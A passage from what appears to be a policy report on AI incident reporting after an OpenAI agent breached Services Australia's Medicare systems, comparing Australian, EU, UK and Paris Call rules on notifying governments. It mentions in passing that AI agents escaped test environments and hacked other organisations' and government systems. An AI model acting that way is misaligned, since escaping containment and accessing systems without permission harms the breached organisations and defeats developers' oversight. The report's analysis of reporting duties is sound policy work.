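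| Australia, critical infrastructure law | Yes | Probably not | Operator, to the government | 12 or 72 hours after the operator learns of it | Only if the operator had noticed |
| Australia, ransomware reporting | Yes | No | Business that pays a ransom, to the government | 72 hours after payment | No |
| Australia, Privacy Act | Yes | No | Holder of the data, to the regulator and those affected | As soon as practicable after an assessment | No |

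OpenAI could have kept quiet without clearly breaking any of these rules. It wrote to Services Australia anyway, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. GovAI points out that the public learned about the wider run of incidents in 2026 from researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

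### Nobody has to warn another country

Lowering the thresholds would not have solved Australia's problem. If California had required a report of any unauthorised access by an AI agent, OpenAI would have told an emergency office in Sacramento by 27 August, but Australia would still have relied on someone choosing to inform it. Legislatures write reporting duties to inform their own authorities. That is reasonable when the product and the people it harms are in the same country, as with a faulty lift, but an agent with internet access can do damage in a country where its developer has no office or customers.

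International cooperation has not filled this gap. A shared definition lets Californian and Australian officials agree on what happened, but only after both have heard about it. Reporting through the OECD form is voluntary. Australia and the United States both belong to the network of national AI institutes, but Australia's institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after Services Australia received the email. The Council of Europe's AI convention would have its parties exchange information about AI's effects on human rights, but Australia has not signed it.

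Governments have accepted such a duty for other dangers. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when a nuclear accident on its territory could send dangerous radiation across their borders. If anything, a duty to notify would be more useful for AI. Monitoring stations can detect radiation that reaches a neighbouring country even if nobody reports it, while an agent's intrusion may leave traces that only its developer can interpret.

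It would need limits, though. A state can only pass on what it knows, so the developer would first have to report to someone. A breached server also stays vulnerable until someone repairs it, so sending the details to dozens of governments could help attackers. Notifying the affected country directly and sending the others a shorter summary would avoid most of that risk.

### Australia's planned rules

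Albanese commissioned the rapid review on the day he announced the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on reporting duties, thresholds and channels, and mentioned Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks misbehaving AI agents, quotes the most relevant recommendations in its post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The fourth extends reporting to near misses and suggests legal protection for developers who disclose them, modelled on existing limits on how officials may use information that companies share after a cyberattack. If the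 government follows both, Australia would cover hazards that the EU's Article 73 does not.

The eighth recommendation, by contrast, asks officials to consider a new offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can deter companies this rich, which is an argument for creating an offence. But developers may report less readily if they fear prosecution, so Australia will have to decide how much of what a company reports can later be used as evidence against it.

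The government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not said how many hours or days companies would have to notify the regulator. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

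A duty of this kind would close the gap for Australia if Australia could enforce it against a company in San Francisco, but it would not help Kenya or Uruguay. If dozens of countries followed Australia, a developer with incidents at more than 100 organisations might have to send dozens of reports with different deadlines and definitions. A common form would then save real work, and governments would have a much better reason to adopt the OECD's than they have had so far.

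### Brussels, London and the Paris Call

The European Commission has pursued the companies under existing law. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position on the research exemption. If it decides that Article 55 covers models still in training, developers will have to report much more of what happens inside their laboratories. Otherwise, the Act will not cover incidents like this one until it is amended.

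The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in its report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*. The report cites agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

Of these responses, only the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security deals directly with sharing warnings. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

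OpenAI's signature matters most here, since in the Medicare case the company knew about the breach while the government did not. But the promise covers only *serious* incidents, and a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor may not qualify. The promise also sets no deadline, so an email sent 29 days after discovery would not clearly break it.
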